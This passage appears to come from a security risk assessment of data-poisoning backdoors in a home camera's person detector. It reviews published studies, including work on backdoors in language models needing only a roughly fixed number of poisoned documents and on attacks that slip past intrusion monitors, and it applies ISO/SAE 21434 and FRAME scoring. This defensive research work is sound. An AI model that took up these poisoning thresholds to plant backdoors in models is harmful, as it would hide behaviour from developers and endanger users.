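The last experiment is relevant to the camera's pre-trained network. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored American detector and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. Accuracy was 74.9 per cent on unmarked Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on marked ones, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form even though the customer's data was clean. An attack through the pre-trained network therefore does not depend on how many clips the attacker can upload.

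### Recent experiments on perception models

More recent experiments use models of the kind found in cars and cameras. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues attacked four models that find lane markings in camera images. The trigger was a patch of mud or a traffic cone on the road, and the attack made the detected lanes disappear, shift sideways or rotate. They assumed the attacker has the training data and knows which model the victim will use.

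Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, attacked detectors that use LiDAR data, the points that a laser scanner measures around a car. Their attacker does not change the labels and cannot see the victim's model. They added a cluster of points to cars in a few training frames, then placed the same cluster on pedestrians and cyclists and counted how many the detector reported as cars.

| Model | Dataset | Poisoned share | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy, clean → poisoned |
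|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT, lanes | CULane (city) | 10% | 76.4% | 75.0 → 74.2 |
| ADNet, lanes | CULane | 10% | 66.5% | 85.5 → 82.4 |
| SCNN, lanes | CULane | 10% | 70.7% | 69.8 → 68.8 |
| RESA, lanes | CULane | 10% | 73.4% | 79.0 → 77.4 |
| LaneATT, lanes | TuSimple (motorway) | 10% | 90.8% | 96.8 → 95.7 |
| ADNet, lanes | TuSimple | 10% | 80.7% | 96.9 → 96.6 |
| SCNN, lanes | TuSimple | 10% | 93.5% | 93.8 → 92.3 |
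| RESA, lanes | TuSimple | 10% | 95.4% | 96.8 → 96.7 |
| PointPillars, LiDAR | KITTI | 0.5% | 73.0% | 63.6 → 57.5 |
| SECOND, LiDAR | KITTI | 10% | 47.5% | 58.7 → 53.4 |

The lane results are strong, but a 10 per cent share is far more than one camera owner could supply. The results also don't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned images. Ten per cent is 8,800 of CULane's 88,000 training images but only 360 of TuSimple's 3,600. The attack worked better on TuSimple with far fewer poisoned images, but TuSimple's motorway scenes are simpler, so the comparison isn't a fair test of either possibility.

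With the same share of poisoned data, the attacker's skill made a big difference. On LaneATT with city images, a plain white square in the corner succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, while carefully placed mud succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. Outdoors, with real cones and 100 photographs, the shifting attack on LaneATT worked 57 per cent of the time. Liao and colleagues expected a drop because they had not retrained the model on images from those roads.

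The PointPillars result looks more worrying because only 16 of 3,260 frames (0.5 per cent) were poisoned, but it comes from a single training run in which Parsons and Li inserted simulated points into recorded scenes. When they used a random cluster of the same size, the detector labelled fewer pedestrians and cyclists as cars (42 per cent), but with either cluster it reported almost none of them correctly. A thousand extra points on a pedestrian might confuse a detector even without poisoning, which would make this partly an evasion attack. Testing the cluster on a detector trained only on clean data would separate the two effects. The fall in ordinary accuracy is also surprisingly large for 16 frames, and the extra fine-tuning may have caused some of it.

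The closest match to a home camera is the *CIS-BA* experiment on YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success rate on a test video rose with the share of poisoned training data and levelled off above 0.9 per cent, while ordinary detection stayed stable. In the camera's training data, 0.9 per cent would be 9,000 clips, nine times as many as one owner uploads.

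*BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a world model, which predicts how a traffic scene will develop so that a car can plan its route. The attack taught the model to leave a delivery rider in a yellow helmet out of its predictions. It was much stronger at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent than at 2.5 per cent, and ordinary planning hardly changed. The backdoor affected the car's planned route for 86.2 per cent of riders in the yellow helmet, but also for 24.6 per cent of similar riders in blue. Ordinary people would sometimes trigger a backdoor this imprecise, which could lead to its discovery.

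In two studies of models that answer questions about pictures, some attacks failed when only a small share of the training data was poisoned. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that some image triggers worked badly at 1 per cent but consistently at about 5 per cent. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that three kinds of backdoor never worked at 0.1 per cent, which is the share a single camera owner can reach. The share alone can be misleading, though, because 0.1 per cent is five examples in a set of 5,000, while in the camera's set it is 1,000.

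### Evidence for a fixed count

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) examines whether the share of poisoned data matters at all. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The team also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

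The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a product maker does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack passed 80 per cent success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the size of the set and k for the number of poisoned examples:

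success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

According to this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success, by about 17 per cent. If an attack needed a fixed share of the data, k would rise a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, but the weak dependence on n is visible in the data without a formula.

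The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is "near-constant" as the dataset grows, but it still depends on other training settings. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning, and a long stretch of clean fine-tuning afterwards brought their success rate close to zero.

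Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but its figures differ. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted a different language-switching backdoor in two small language models. One model needed about 500 poisoned examples alongside 100,000 clean ones. The other needed a few thousand in a set of 30,000. They also found that the same share of poisoned examples could succeed in a large training set and fail completely in a small one.

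The 2025 study did not follow backdoors through the full further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In simplified versions of that training, its backdoors mostly disappeared. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that survived the full training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. But the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the original training data, hundreds of times the share in the 2025 study's 13-billion-weight model, so this result does not show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive.

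### Whether the result applies to a camera

A camera's detector may not behave like these language models. A trigger phrase has the same characters every time, while a patterned coat looks different depending on distance, angle, folds and lighting. The phrase also doesn't occur in the clean text, whereas a person in a patterned coat still has a face and legs, which hundreds of thousands of clean clips teach the detector to recognise as a person. The poisoned clips therefore contradict the clean ones to some extent, so their share of the training data should matter. In earlier experiments, Dunnett and colleagues also found that attacks using only data did not reliably make detectors miss objects.

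A detector that runs on a cheap processor also has far fewer weights than a language model, so it may have less room for an extra rule. Larger language models may learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution of the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same, and the number of poisoned examples needed still hardly changed.

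Some evidence from images goes further than a fixed count of poisoned examples, because adding clean data made the backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that recognised handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 per cent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised the figure to 60.5 per cent.

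The likely reason is that the first network could fit its training data by learning that the shapes of 0 to 4 mean 7, without paying attention to the patch. The clean images ruled that out, leaving the patch as the only explanation. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not have this effect. Clarke and colleagues describe it with a simple regression model, in which p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones:

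strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m)).

Here q is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, while a and c are constants. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. However many clean examples there are, the strength cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p), a limit that depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

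The digit result comes from a toy network and concerns whether a backdoor spreads to kinds of image the attacker never poisoned. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time, with or without the clean data. For the camera, the equivalent question is whether clips filmed in the attacker's garden would affect detection at other houses, as the burglar needs them to. The maker's million clips would supply many examples of people without the pattern for contrast.

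Dilution eventually weakened the backdoor in one of Clarke and colleagues' language experiments. Training programs process examples in small batches, and the attack's success fell once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. If the camera maker used batches of 256 clips, 1,000 poisoned clips in a million would put about one in every fourth batch, which is below that threshold. But Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo one example at a time, with fewer than one poisoned example in every thousand, and still needed about the same number of poisoned examples. Nobody can yet predict which of these results a camera maker's training will resemble.

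### Federated learning

In federated learning, the relevant share is the proportion of devices that the attacker controls. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) argues that earlier papers assumed far more compromised devices than an attacker could get in a large commercial system. With realistic shares, attacks meant to lower overall accuracy did much less damage than those papers suggested, even when the server used only simple defences that needed little computation.

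This is partly because the server usually selects only a few devices for each round of training. Suppose the camera maker switched to federated learning on all 200,000 cameras, and an attacker controlled 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent. If each round used 100 cameras chosen at random, about nine rounds in ten would include none of the attacker's. In those rounds, updates from the other cameras would tend to undo the damage.

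NIST's more recent account is consistent with Shejwalkar and colleagues' result on general damage but treats backdoors separately. A maker can therefore use the result as evidence about general damage, but not as a reason to dismiss backdoors, which can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

### Two estimates for the camera

The evidence leaves two possible rules for the camera, and the threshold in each is an assumption. Under the first, the attacker must poison 0.1 per cent of the training set. Under the second, 250 poisoned clips are enough, whatever the size of the set. The figure of 250 comes from work on language models and is used here only to make a calculation possible.

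| Clips in the training set | Needed if 0.1 per cent is required | Needed if 250 clips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 250 |

Under the share rule, the attacker needs 1,000 of the current 1,000,000 clips. One owner who uploads 1,000 clips a month has just enough. If the maker bought another million clean clips, the attacker would need 2,000, and that owner would fall short. The reseller, with 800 clips a month at the average owner's rate, would fall short even now.

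Under the count rule, the same owner has enough after about eight days, and the reseller has more than three times the number needed. Buying another million clips would cost the maker money and give it no protection. The maker would have to limit what each person can contribute or find the false labels.

Even if the share rule is right, enlarging the training set makes the attack harder only if the attacker cannot add to the extra data. Suppose the maker doubled the set by keeping two months of everything instead of one. The attacker would need 2,000 clips but would have two months to upload them, so the required upload rate would stay the same.

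The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of rule. An attacker uploading 1,000 clips per account would need nine accounts at the 0.9 per cent threshold from the umbrella experiment and 100 at the 10 per cent threshold used for lane detection.

### A pilot on the maker's own pipeline

The maker can replace both assumptions with measurements. In a pilot, staff film volunteers wearing a test pattern, label the clips as showing nobody and add them to an isolated copy of the training set. They then train the detector with the usual code and settings and measure how often it misses people wearing the pattern. They should keep the usual clean clips in the set, because Clarke and colleagues' results show that testing poisoned data by itself can greatly underestimate its effect.

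The first series replaces 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 of the full set of 1,000,000 clips with poisoned ones. The model with no poisoned clips is essential because some patterns confuse a detector even without poisoning. The maker should train each version at least three times because results vary between runs.

Suppose the backdoor starts to work at about 1,000 clips. A second series on half the training set then shows which rule is closer to the truth:

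- if 500 poisoned clips in 500,000 work about as well as 1,000 in 1,000,000, the share matters;
- if 500 work clearly less well, but 1,000 in 500,000 work about as well as 1,000 in 1,000,000, the count matters.

Every run should train the detector for the same number of passes through the data. With three runs of each version, the two series take 24 training runs, which is a lot for a product that normally needs one a month. A maker could start with the versions with no poisoned clips and with 1,000, which are enough to show whether a single owner is a threat.

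The test clips should show different people and houses from the poisoned ones, and the maker should measure the miss rate per visit as well as per image. Published success rates mostly refer to single images or objects, but a camera records a visitor in many frames and has to detect them in only one. If a backdoor hid a person in 90 per cent of frames and the frames were independent, the person would go undetected across ten frames only 35 per cent of the time. Successive frames are very similar, so the real figure would be higher, and the maker can find out how much higher only by testing whole visits. With 400 test visits and a miss rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points, or more if many of the visits are to the same few houses.

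If a pilot attack succeeds, the amount of poisoned data it used is enough for an attacker with no special skill. A failed pilot is weaker evidence, because a better-chosen pattern might work with fewer clips, just as the carefully placed mud worked better than the white square. If 1,000 clips fail, the assessor can record that this simple attack failed at that volume with these settings, but not that every attack needs more than 1,000 clips.

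## Rating feasibility, impact and risk

The camera maker will decide what to fix first using the risk values, which combine feasibility and impact on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 5 rather than 2 would therefore give the poisoning attack a much higher priority.

### The attack-potential method

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five things an attacker needs. More points mean more effort, and therefore lower feasibility. Breier and Hou reproduce the annex's values:

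| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

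A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, preparing the attack and carrying it out. The window of opportunity is the access an attacker can get to the target and how long it lasts. All these values are examples, and a maker can set its own.

The simplest of the three methods rates feasibility only by where the attacker connects from. Attacks over a network rate high, and those that need physical access rate very low. This wouldn't help the camera maker distinguish an owner's uploads from a break-in to the training servers, because both come over the internet. If the assessor counted the final walk past a house as physical access, both would rate very low instead.

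### Scoring two camera paths

The two paths below lead to the same backdoor. In one, an owner uploads 1,000 falsely labelled clips. In the other, an intruder breaks into the store that holds the training clips and changes them. The points are judgements for this invented product.

| Factor | Poisoned owner uploads | Points | Breach of the training store | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month of filming and uploading | 4 | Up to six months to find a way in and use it | 17 |
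| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: corrections feed a monthly retraining, with no upload limit | 3 | Confidential: how the maker stores and protects its data | 7 |
| Window | Easy: the attacker's own account, before the monthly cut-off | 1 | Moderate: access has to last until the changes are made | 4 |
| Equipment | A camera and a coat | 0 | An ordinary computer | 0 |
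| Total | High feasibility | 11 | Very low feasibility | 34 |

The owner's scores for expertise and knowledge are somewhat cautious. Someone with no technical skill who guessed that the maker trains on corrections would score 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which is still high feasibility. There is less room for the scores to rise, because an attack that required an expert would score 14 and drop to medium.

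#### One month or six

The largest uncertainty is in the elapsed time. If the owner's attack takes up to six months instead of one, its total becomes

17 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 24,

which is low feasibility, two levels down and one point short of very low. Nothing else about the attack has changed.

The camera's release schedule makes this a practical problem. The attacker uploads clips for a month, waits for the update and tests the backdoor on their own camera. If it fails, they try another coat the next month, which takes the total past one month and into the 17-point band. Even the first attempt only just fits within a month if it needs all 1,000 clips. Applied strictly, the method would rate the same attack two levels lower if the maker takes five days to train and release a model than if it does so overnight.

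The jump from 4 to 17 points makes some sense when an attack takes six months of skilled work. Here the attacker spends most of the time waiting for the next release, and the work itself might take a few evenings.

Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity for attacks on car hardware. In one of their examples, an electromagnetic pulse makes a chip skip its check on new firmware. This attack can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who carries it out. It scores 27, or very low, for the first person to do it, who needs months. It scores 11, or high, for someone who follows a published recipe on a unit they own. With the same recipe, it scores 15 for a repair workshop and 21 for a stranger who needs access to someone else's car.

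They also cite criticism from within the industry. Greiner and colleagues reported that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality, and that analysts differ greatly in how they understand the window of opportunity. Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models for automated driving, concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

Automating the work removes some of the inconsistency. In *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute inconsistent manual results to cognitive bias, subjective assumptions and missed details. Their tool uses language models to build the attack paths, rate each one and base the risk level on the easiest path. Across four car projects, the tool found 11 attack paths that penetration testers then confirmed. A successful penetration test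 shows that a path exists, but it doesn't establish whether another attacker would need one month or six to exploit it.

#### Which score to use before testing

For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou propose that an assessor give no credit for resistance that nobody has demonstrated. A low feasibility rating implies that the product resists the attack, so without evidence of this, the assessor should score the attack as if the attacker were following a known recipe.

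The rule suits poisoning. An assessor who gives the owner's attack 17 points for time claims that the detector will usually fail to learn the backdoor from 1,000 clips. The maker hasn't tested this, so the initial score should be 11. A pilot on the maker's own pipeline could justify a higher score later.

The breach score of 34 may also be too high. AI agents now find known weaknesses quickly, so an assessor might reduce the time needed to a month and the expertise to proficient. The total would then be 4 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 18, or medium feasibility.

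### Data volume and training outcomes

The method has no entry for how much data an attacker must supply. The table below uses four estimates of the poisoned data needed. They come from research on language models, an assumed share, a video experiment with an umbrella, and work on lane detection. The table assumes 1,000 clips and one €100 camera per account.

| Requirement | Clips | Accounts | Cost of cameras | Attack-potential score |
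|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 clips | 250 | 1 | €100 | 11 |
| 0.1 per cent of the training set | 1,000 | 1 | €100 | 11 |
| 0.9 per cent | 9,000 | 9 | €900 | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 100,000 | 100 | €10,000 | 11 |

The score stays at 11 because a camera counts as standard equipment no matter how many the attacker buys. An assessor could argue that running 100 accounts takes an expert, which would add three points and lower the rating to medium. That correction would be sensible, but it would record quantity under expertise, where a later reader is unlikely to look for it.

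The method also has no entry for chance. When an intruder steals a signing key, the forged update works. An attacker who poisons a training set finds out only after the training run. Suppose each monthly attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The attacker then succeeds within one month 30 per cent of the time, and within six months

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88,

or 88 per cent of the time. With these odds, an assessor could defend either 4 or 17 points for elapsed time. A failed attempt costs the attacker little, since the camera and the account are still there the next month.

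The maker can keep the five factors and add two lines to each poisoning path. The first would compare the number of clips the attacker needs with the number they can supply, and cite the evidence for the number needed. The second would give the estimated chance of success per retraining. If the estimates are too uncertain to pick one elapsed time, the assessor should record both totals and the assumption behind each.

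#### Planting a backdoor and using it

A backdoor can also remain usable after the work of planting it is done. Breier and Hou explain that evaluators who certify smart cards rate the work of creating an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

The camera's backdoor is much easier to use than to plant. Once the poisoned model has been released, anyone who learns the pattern can use the backdoor straight away by wearing the coat. They need no account, skill or special equipment, so their attack scores about 1, for an easy window of opportunity. The person who planted the backdoor could sell the pattern, or somebody could post it online. An assessor who scores only the planting would miss most of the people who could use the backdoor.

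### Impact on one house and on the whole fleet

The damage scenario is a burglary that the camera should have reported. For a single house, a reasonable rating might be:

- safety: moderate, because a resident without an alert could run into the burglar;
- financial: major, because the household could lose several thousand euros but would recover;
- operational: major, because the camera fails at its main task and the owner doesn't know;
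- privacy: negligible, because nobody sees the owner's clips.

The highest of these is major.

A burglar can spray paint on this camera's lens, which takes no skill and scores about 1 point. An owner can poison its model, which scores 11. Both attacks have high feasibility and lead to a burglary of the house with major impact. The standard's example matrix gives that combination a risk value of 4, so the assessor would record 4 for each attack.

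The painted lens affects one house. The owner can see that the picture has gone dark and can fix it by cleaning the lens. The poisoned model is on all 200,000 cameras. Each camera still reports ordinary visitors, so its owner has no reason to suspect a problem, and replacing the camera doesn't help because the new one downloads the same model. The maker has to find the poisoned clips, retrain the model and send out another update.

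A burglar still has to travel to each of the 200,000 houses, which makes a backdoor in a camera less dangerous than a remote command that switches off every camera at once. But if burglars used the pattern at just one house in a thousand, there would be 200 unreported burglaries. At €3,000 each, the loss would be €600,000, compared with €3,000 for the painted lens. A per-device rating leaves out this total because it covers only what happens to the owner of one camera.

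Breier and Hou call the missing information leverage. An attack has local leverage if its effects stay on the unit attacked. It has extended leverage if it compromises something that many units share, such as a common key, or defeats a check on which other protections depend. For a hardware attack with major impact, their rule calls for a documented evaluation of the product's resistance if leverage is local, and for test results that the assessor can review if it is extended. The rule was designed for attacks on finished hardware and excludes the supply chain. Still, the camera's units share weights in much the same way as they would share a common key.

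The camera maker could include scale in the impact rating by, for example, raising the impact one level whenever a single altered asset reaches more than 1,000 households. This rule takes the burglary scenario from major to severe. The assessor should then not add points for scale anywhere else, or it would count twice. It also helps to write the number of cameras beside the rating, because severe is the top of the scale and two million cameras would get the same rating as 200,000.

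### The camera's initial risk values

The table below applies the standard's example matrix to both paths, with the owner's path scored at one month and at six.

| Attack path | Points | Feasibility | Risk for one house (major) | Risk for the fleet (severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner uploads, one month | 11 | High | 4 | 5 |
| Owner uploads, up to six months | 24 | Low | 2 | 3 |
| Breach of the training store | 34 | Very low | 1 | 2 |

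The threat scenario takes the rating of its easiest path, so its initial risk value is 5. The assessor should note beside this value that it depends on an untested assumption about how easily the detector learns the backdoor. With the more cautious breach score of 18, the break-in would also have a risk value of 4, so stopping the owner's attack alone wouldn't lower the scenario's risk value much.

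The value does not reflect how likely anyone is to try the attack, a likelihood that a manufacturer selling in the EU has to consider separately under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Attacks that nobody notices

The risk value also leaves out whether the maker would notice the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) shows how much the value can miss as a result. The attack targets a lane-keeping system in a simulated small electric car travelling at 20 km/h. The attacker has access to the car's internal network and falsifies one measurement, the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

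In one attack, the attacker records normal network traffic and fits a statistical model that predicts the next measurement. They then send the prediction plus a small, slowly growing error. The controller acts on the false value and steers the car out of its lane. The car ended up about 1.25 metres from its intended path, beyond the 0.9-metre limit, and stayed outside the lane for 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds.

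Seven intrusion monitors were each set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal samples. Ud din and Ahmed compared their attack with a version that uses the car's confidential design data and with several cruder attacks.

| Attack | Points | Feasibility | Highest alarm rate of any monitor | Standard risk value | Adjusted for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, from recorded traffic | 8 | High | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
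| Stealthy, from design data | 21 | Low | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
| Replay of old measurements | 8 | High | 79.2% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Measurement frozen at one value | 1 | High | 66.2% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Random values | 1 | High | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Measurement withheld | 1 | High | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

Five of the six attacks received the maximum risk value, although the monitors barely noticed one of them and flagged another every time. The last column comes from a formula that the paper proposes:

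adjusted risk = 1 + I × F × E.

I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility, which the standard already combines as 1 + I × F in another example. E is the share of attacked samples that the best monitor fails to flag.

The standard risk value leaves something out here, but the correction goes too far. The frozen measurement sent the simulated car 64 metres off course, yet its risk value drops from 5 to 2.35 because a monitor flagged two thirds of the samples. The discount would be justified only if the alarm led to a response that prevented the harm, and the experiment included no such response.

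The attacker in the study falsified live measurements, and the lane-keeping system has no trained model to poison. The study is therefore evidence of a gap in the rating method, but it does not show how detectable poisoning is.

The gap still matters for the camera. One owner might try to make the detector less accurate overall, while another might plant a backdoor. Both attacks could score 11 points, and an assessor might rate both severe. Suppose the maker's release test would catch 90 per cent of the attempts to reduce overall accuracy and none of the backdoors. For severe impact and high feasibility, I × F is 4, so the adjusted risk would be 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 for the first attack and 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 for the backdoor. The discount is better justified here than in the car, because a model that fails the release test never reaches a customer.

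### Scores based on expert opinion

Researchers have also built scoring systems specifically for attacks on machine learning. Bitton and colleagues' system scores the severity of each attack based on the access and knowledge the attacker needs and the attack's impact, complexity and success rate.

The weights come from eight experts in security and machine learning. They answered questions such as how much harder one kind of access is for an attacker to get than another, on a nine-level scale. For example, an expert might consider access to the training data three times as hard to get as access to a sensor, and access to the model file six times as hard. These answers give weights in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6, or 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the same expert also said that the training data was harder to reach than the model file, the answers would conflict. The researchers measured these conflicts and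 asked experts to revise answers that were too inconsistent.

The experts agreed well: their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They considered the attacker's access and knowledge the most important part of the score. They rated the deployed model file as the hardest to access, training data as also difficult, and sensor data and similar public data as easy.

Poisoning attacks received relatively low severity scores despite their impact, which Bitton and colleagues attribute to the attacker's need to write to the training set. This is reasonable for a company that keeps its data to itself, but the camera maker lets 50,000 account holders write to its training set through its app, so the main reason for the low score doesn't apply. The experts' agreement doesn't prevent this kind of error, because all eight were answering a general question about access, not assessing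 this camera.

Huang and colleagues object that weights chosen by experts are subjective, which makes the results hard to reproduce and audit in another organisation. In their framework, an assessor scores each security control from 0 to 3 using evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. Fixed rules then turn these scores into a feasibility level for each attack technique, so the same scores always give the same level. This would stop two assessors at the camera maker from disagreeing about one month or six. But somebody still has to write the rules, including how much a given control hinders poisoning, and a mistake in them would be repeated in every assessment that relied on it.

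### FRAME

Shapira and colleagues rely less on opinion and more on published experiments. Their tool, FRAME, starts with a questionnaire about the product and one chosen attacker. The answers become numbers from 0 to 1. For the camera maker, the questions would include how easily an owner can alter training data, how easily they can alter labels, and how bad a backdoor would be.

#### How the score works

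FRAME multiplies the scores of all the factors relevant to an attack. If attack a depends on factors with scores f₁ to fₘ, its feasibility is

F(a) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

It calculates this separately for attacks triggered digitally, such as by sending a file, and physically, such as by wearing a coat. It then takes logarithms and rescales them to give a score, N(a), which is 1 for the most feasible attack on this product and 0 for the least feasible.

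The next ingredient is a success rate, R(a), from a collection of published attacks. If the collection contains experiments that match both the attack and the product, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the match step by step and takes a weighted average in which closer matches count more. The likelihood for each kind of trigger is

L(a) = N(a) × R(a),

and the two kinds combine as

L_total = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical).

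The final score is 10 × L_total × I(a), capped at 10, where I(a) is the impact.

Multiplying the factors tends to give backdoors lower feasibility scores than evasion attacks, because backdoors depend on factors from both training and use and so have more of them. If every factor scored 0.8, an attack with ten factors would have a feasibility of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and one with five would have 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. For the camera owner, several of these factors overlap. The same account lets them upload clips and change labels, but FRAME multiplies the two factors as if the attacker had to overcome each separately.

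#### The impact formula

The paper's text explains that impact rises with the number of harms and with their severity. The printed formula does the opposite. For harms with severities s₁ to sₚ, it reads

I(a) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₚ).

For two harms of severity 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives an impact of (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. If both severities were zero, it would give 1, the highest possible impact. The complement, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, matches the text's description. For an attack with likelihood 0.4, the final score is 0.4 with the printed formula and 3.6 with the complement.

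This is probably a misprint rather than a software error. In a test on an email filter, the top-ranked attack was an evasion attack with a score of 7.48. An evasion attack causes only one of the listed harms, so with the printed formula this score would require a severity of about 0.25 or less. But the filter's owners considered such attacks among the most severe. Anyone who programs the method from the paper should use the complement.

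#### Comparing products

Because of the rescaling, the scores cannot be used to measure an improvement that makes every attack harder by the same factor. Suppose the camera faces three attacks with feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. After taking logarithms and rescaling, these become 1, 0.5 and 0. If the maker then improves the camera so that every attack is ten times harder, the feasibilities fall to 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, but the rescaled values are still 1, 0.5 and 0. (This ignores a tiny constant in the formula that prevents taking the logarithm of zero.)

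The least feasible attack also gets 0, even if it is quite practical. FRAME can therefore rank the attacks on one product, but a score of 6 for one camera and 4 for another doesn't show that the first is at greater risk. Success rates and impacts aren't rescaled this way, so some of the difference between two products may be real, but you can't tell how much from the final scores.

#### The published success rates

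A language model extracted the success rates from papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8. If each record was either right or wrong, the margin of error for a sample of this size is about 11 percentage points either way. This much error in one of the main inputs may be acceptable for a ranking, but it is large for a score reported to three decimal places.

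A correctly extracted figure can be just as misleading. For each record, the paper lists fields including the model, the dataset and the attacker's knowledge, but not the share of the data the attacker poisoned. FRAME could therefore take a success rate above 90 per cent from an experiment that poisoned a tenth of the training set and apply it to an owner who controls a thousandth. The questionnaire wouldn't correct this, because it asks how easily the attacker can alter training data, but not how much of it. The experts who reviewed FRAME noticed a similar gap for attacks on finished models and suggested a question about the number of queries.

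Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications in FRAME's collection, so the camera maker is more likely to find a close match than the makers of most other products. FRAME also separates physical success rates from digital ones, which were higher in every field. The physical rates are the relevant comparison for a coat worn outdoors.

#### Tests on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six working systems. Online shops use three of them to score customer reviews, rank product photographs and judge a product's relevance to a search. The other three filter malicious email, direct traffic in a mobile network and aim a communications satellite's beams.

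Developers and researchers who worked with each system completed the questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with the highest-ranked threats. Three experts in attacks on machine learning also reviewed the results together. On average, they rated the rankings 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy, and the individual attack scores 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

These are high marks, but the experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, and people tend to accept a plausible list they are shown. A better test would have had the experts rank the threats themselves first. The results also can't show whether the scores predict successful attacks, because nobody attacked the systems.

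The mobile network is the most relevant case for the camera. The attacker controls a group of infected devices, and the network retrains its model on the data they send. FRAME ranked a clean-label backdoor first in this case, with a score of 7.0, and the experts agreed. So the method can identify ordinary users as a threat when they supply training data, at least if whoever completes the questionnaire reports that users can supply it.

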